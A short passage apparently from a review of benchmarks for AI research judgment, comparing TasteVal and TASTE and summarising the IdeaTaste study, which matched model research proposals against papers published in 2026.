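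A model can therefore make good research decisions even if models predict researchers' preferences poorly. The two tests measure different skills, since a model in *TasteVal* sees the result of each experiment before choosing the next, while a model in *TASTE* judges an untried plan. But both tests show why agreement with people is a poor measure of quality once a model may know better than they do. If Opus 5.5 disagrees with an expert about which experiment to run, *TasteVal* gives some reason to side with the model.

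In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025, asked them for research proposals in four fields, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers the same communities published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the published research but fell far short on specific approaches. What a community publishes depends partly on funding and fashion, so even a perfect match would show only that a model could predict what researchers do, not what they would endorse after careful thought.
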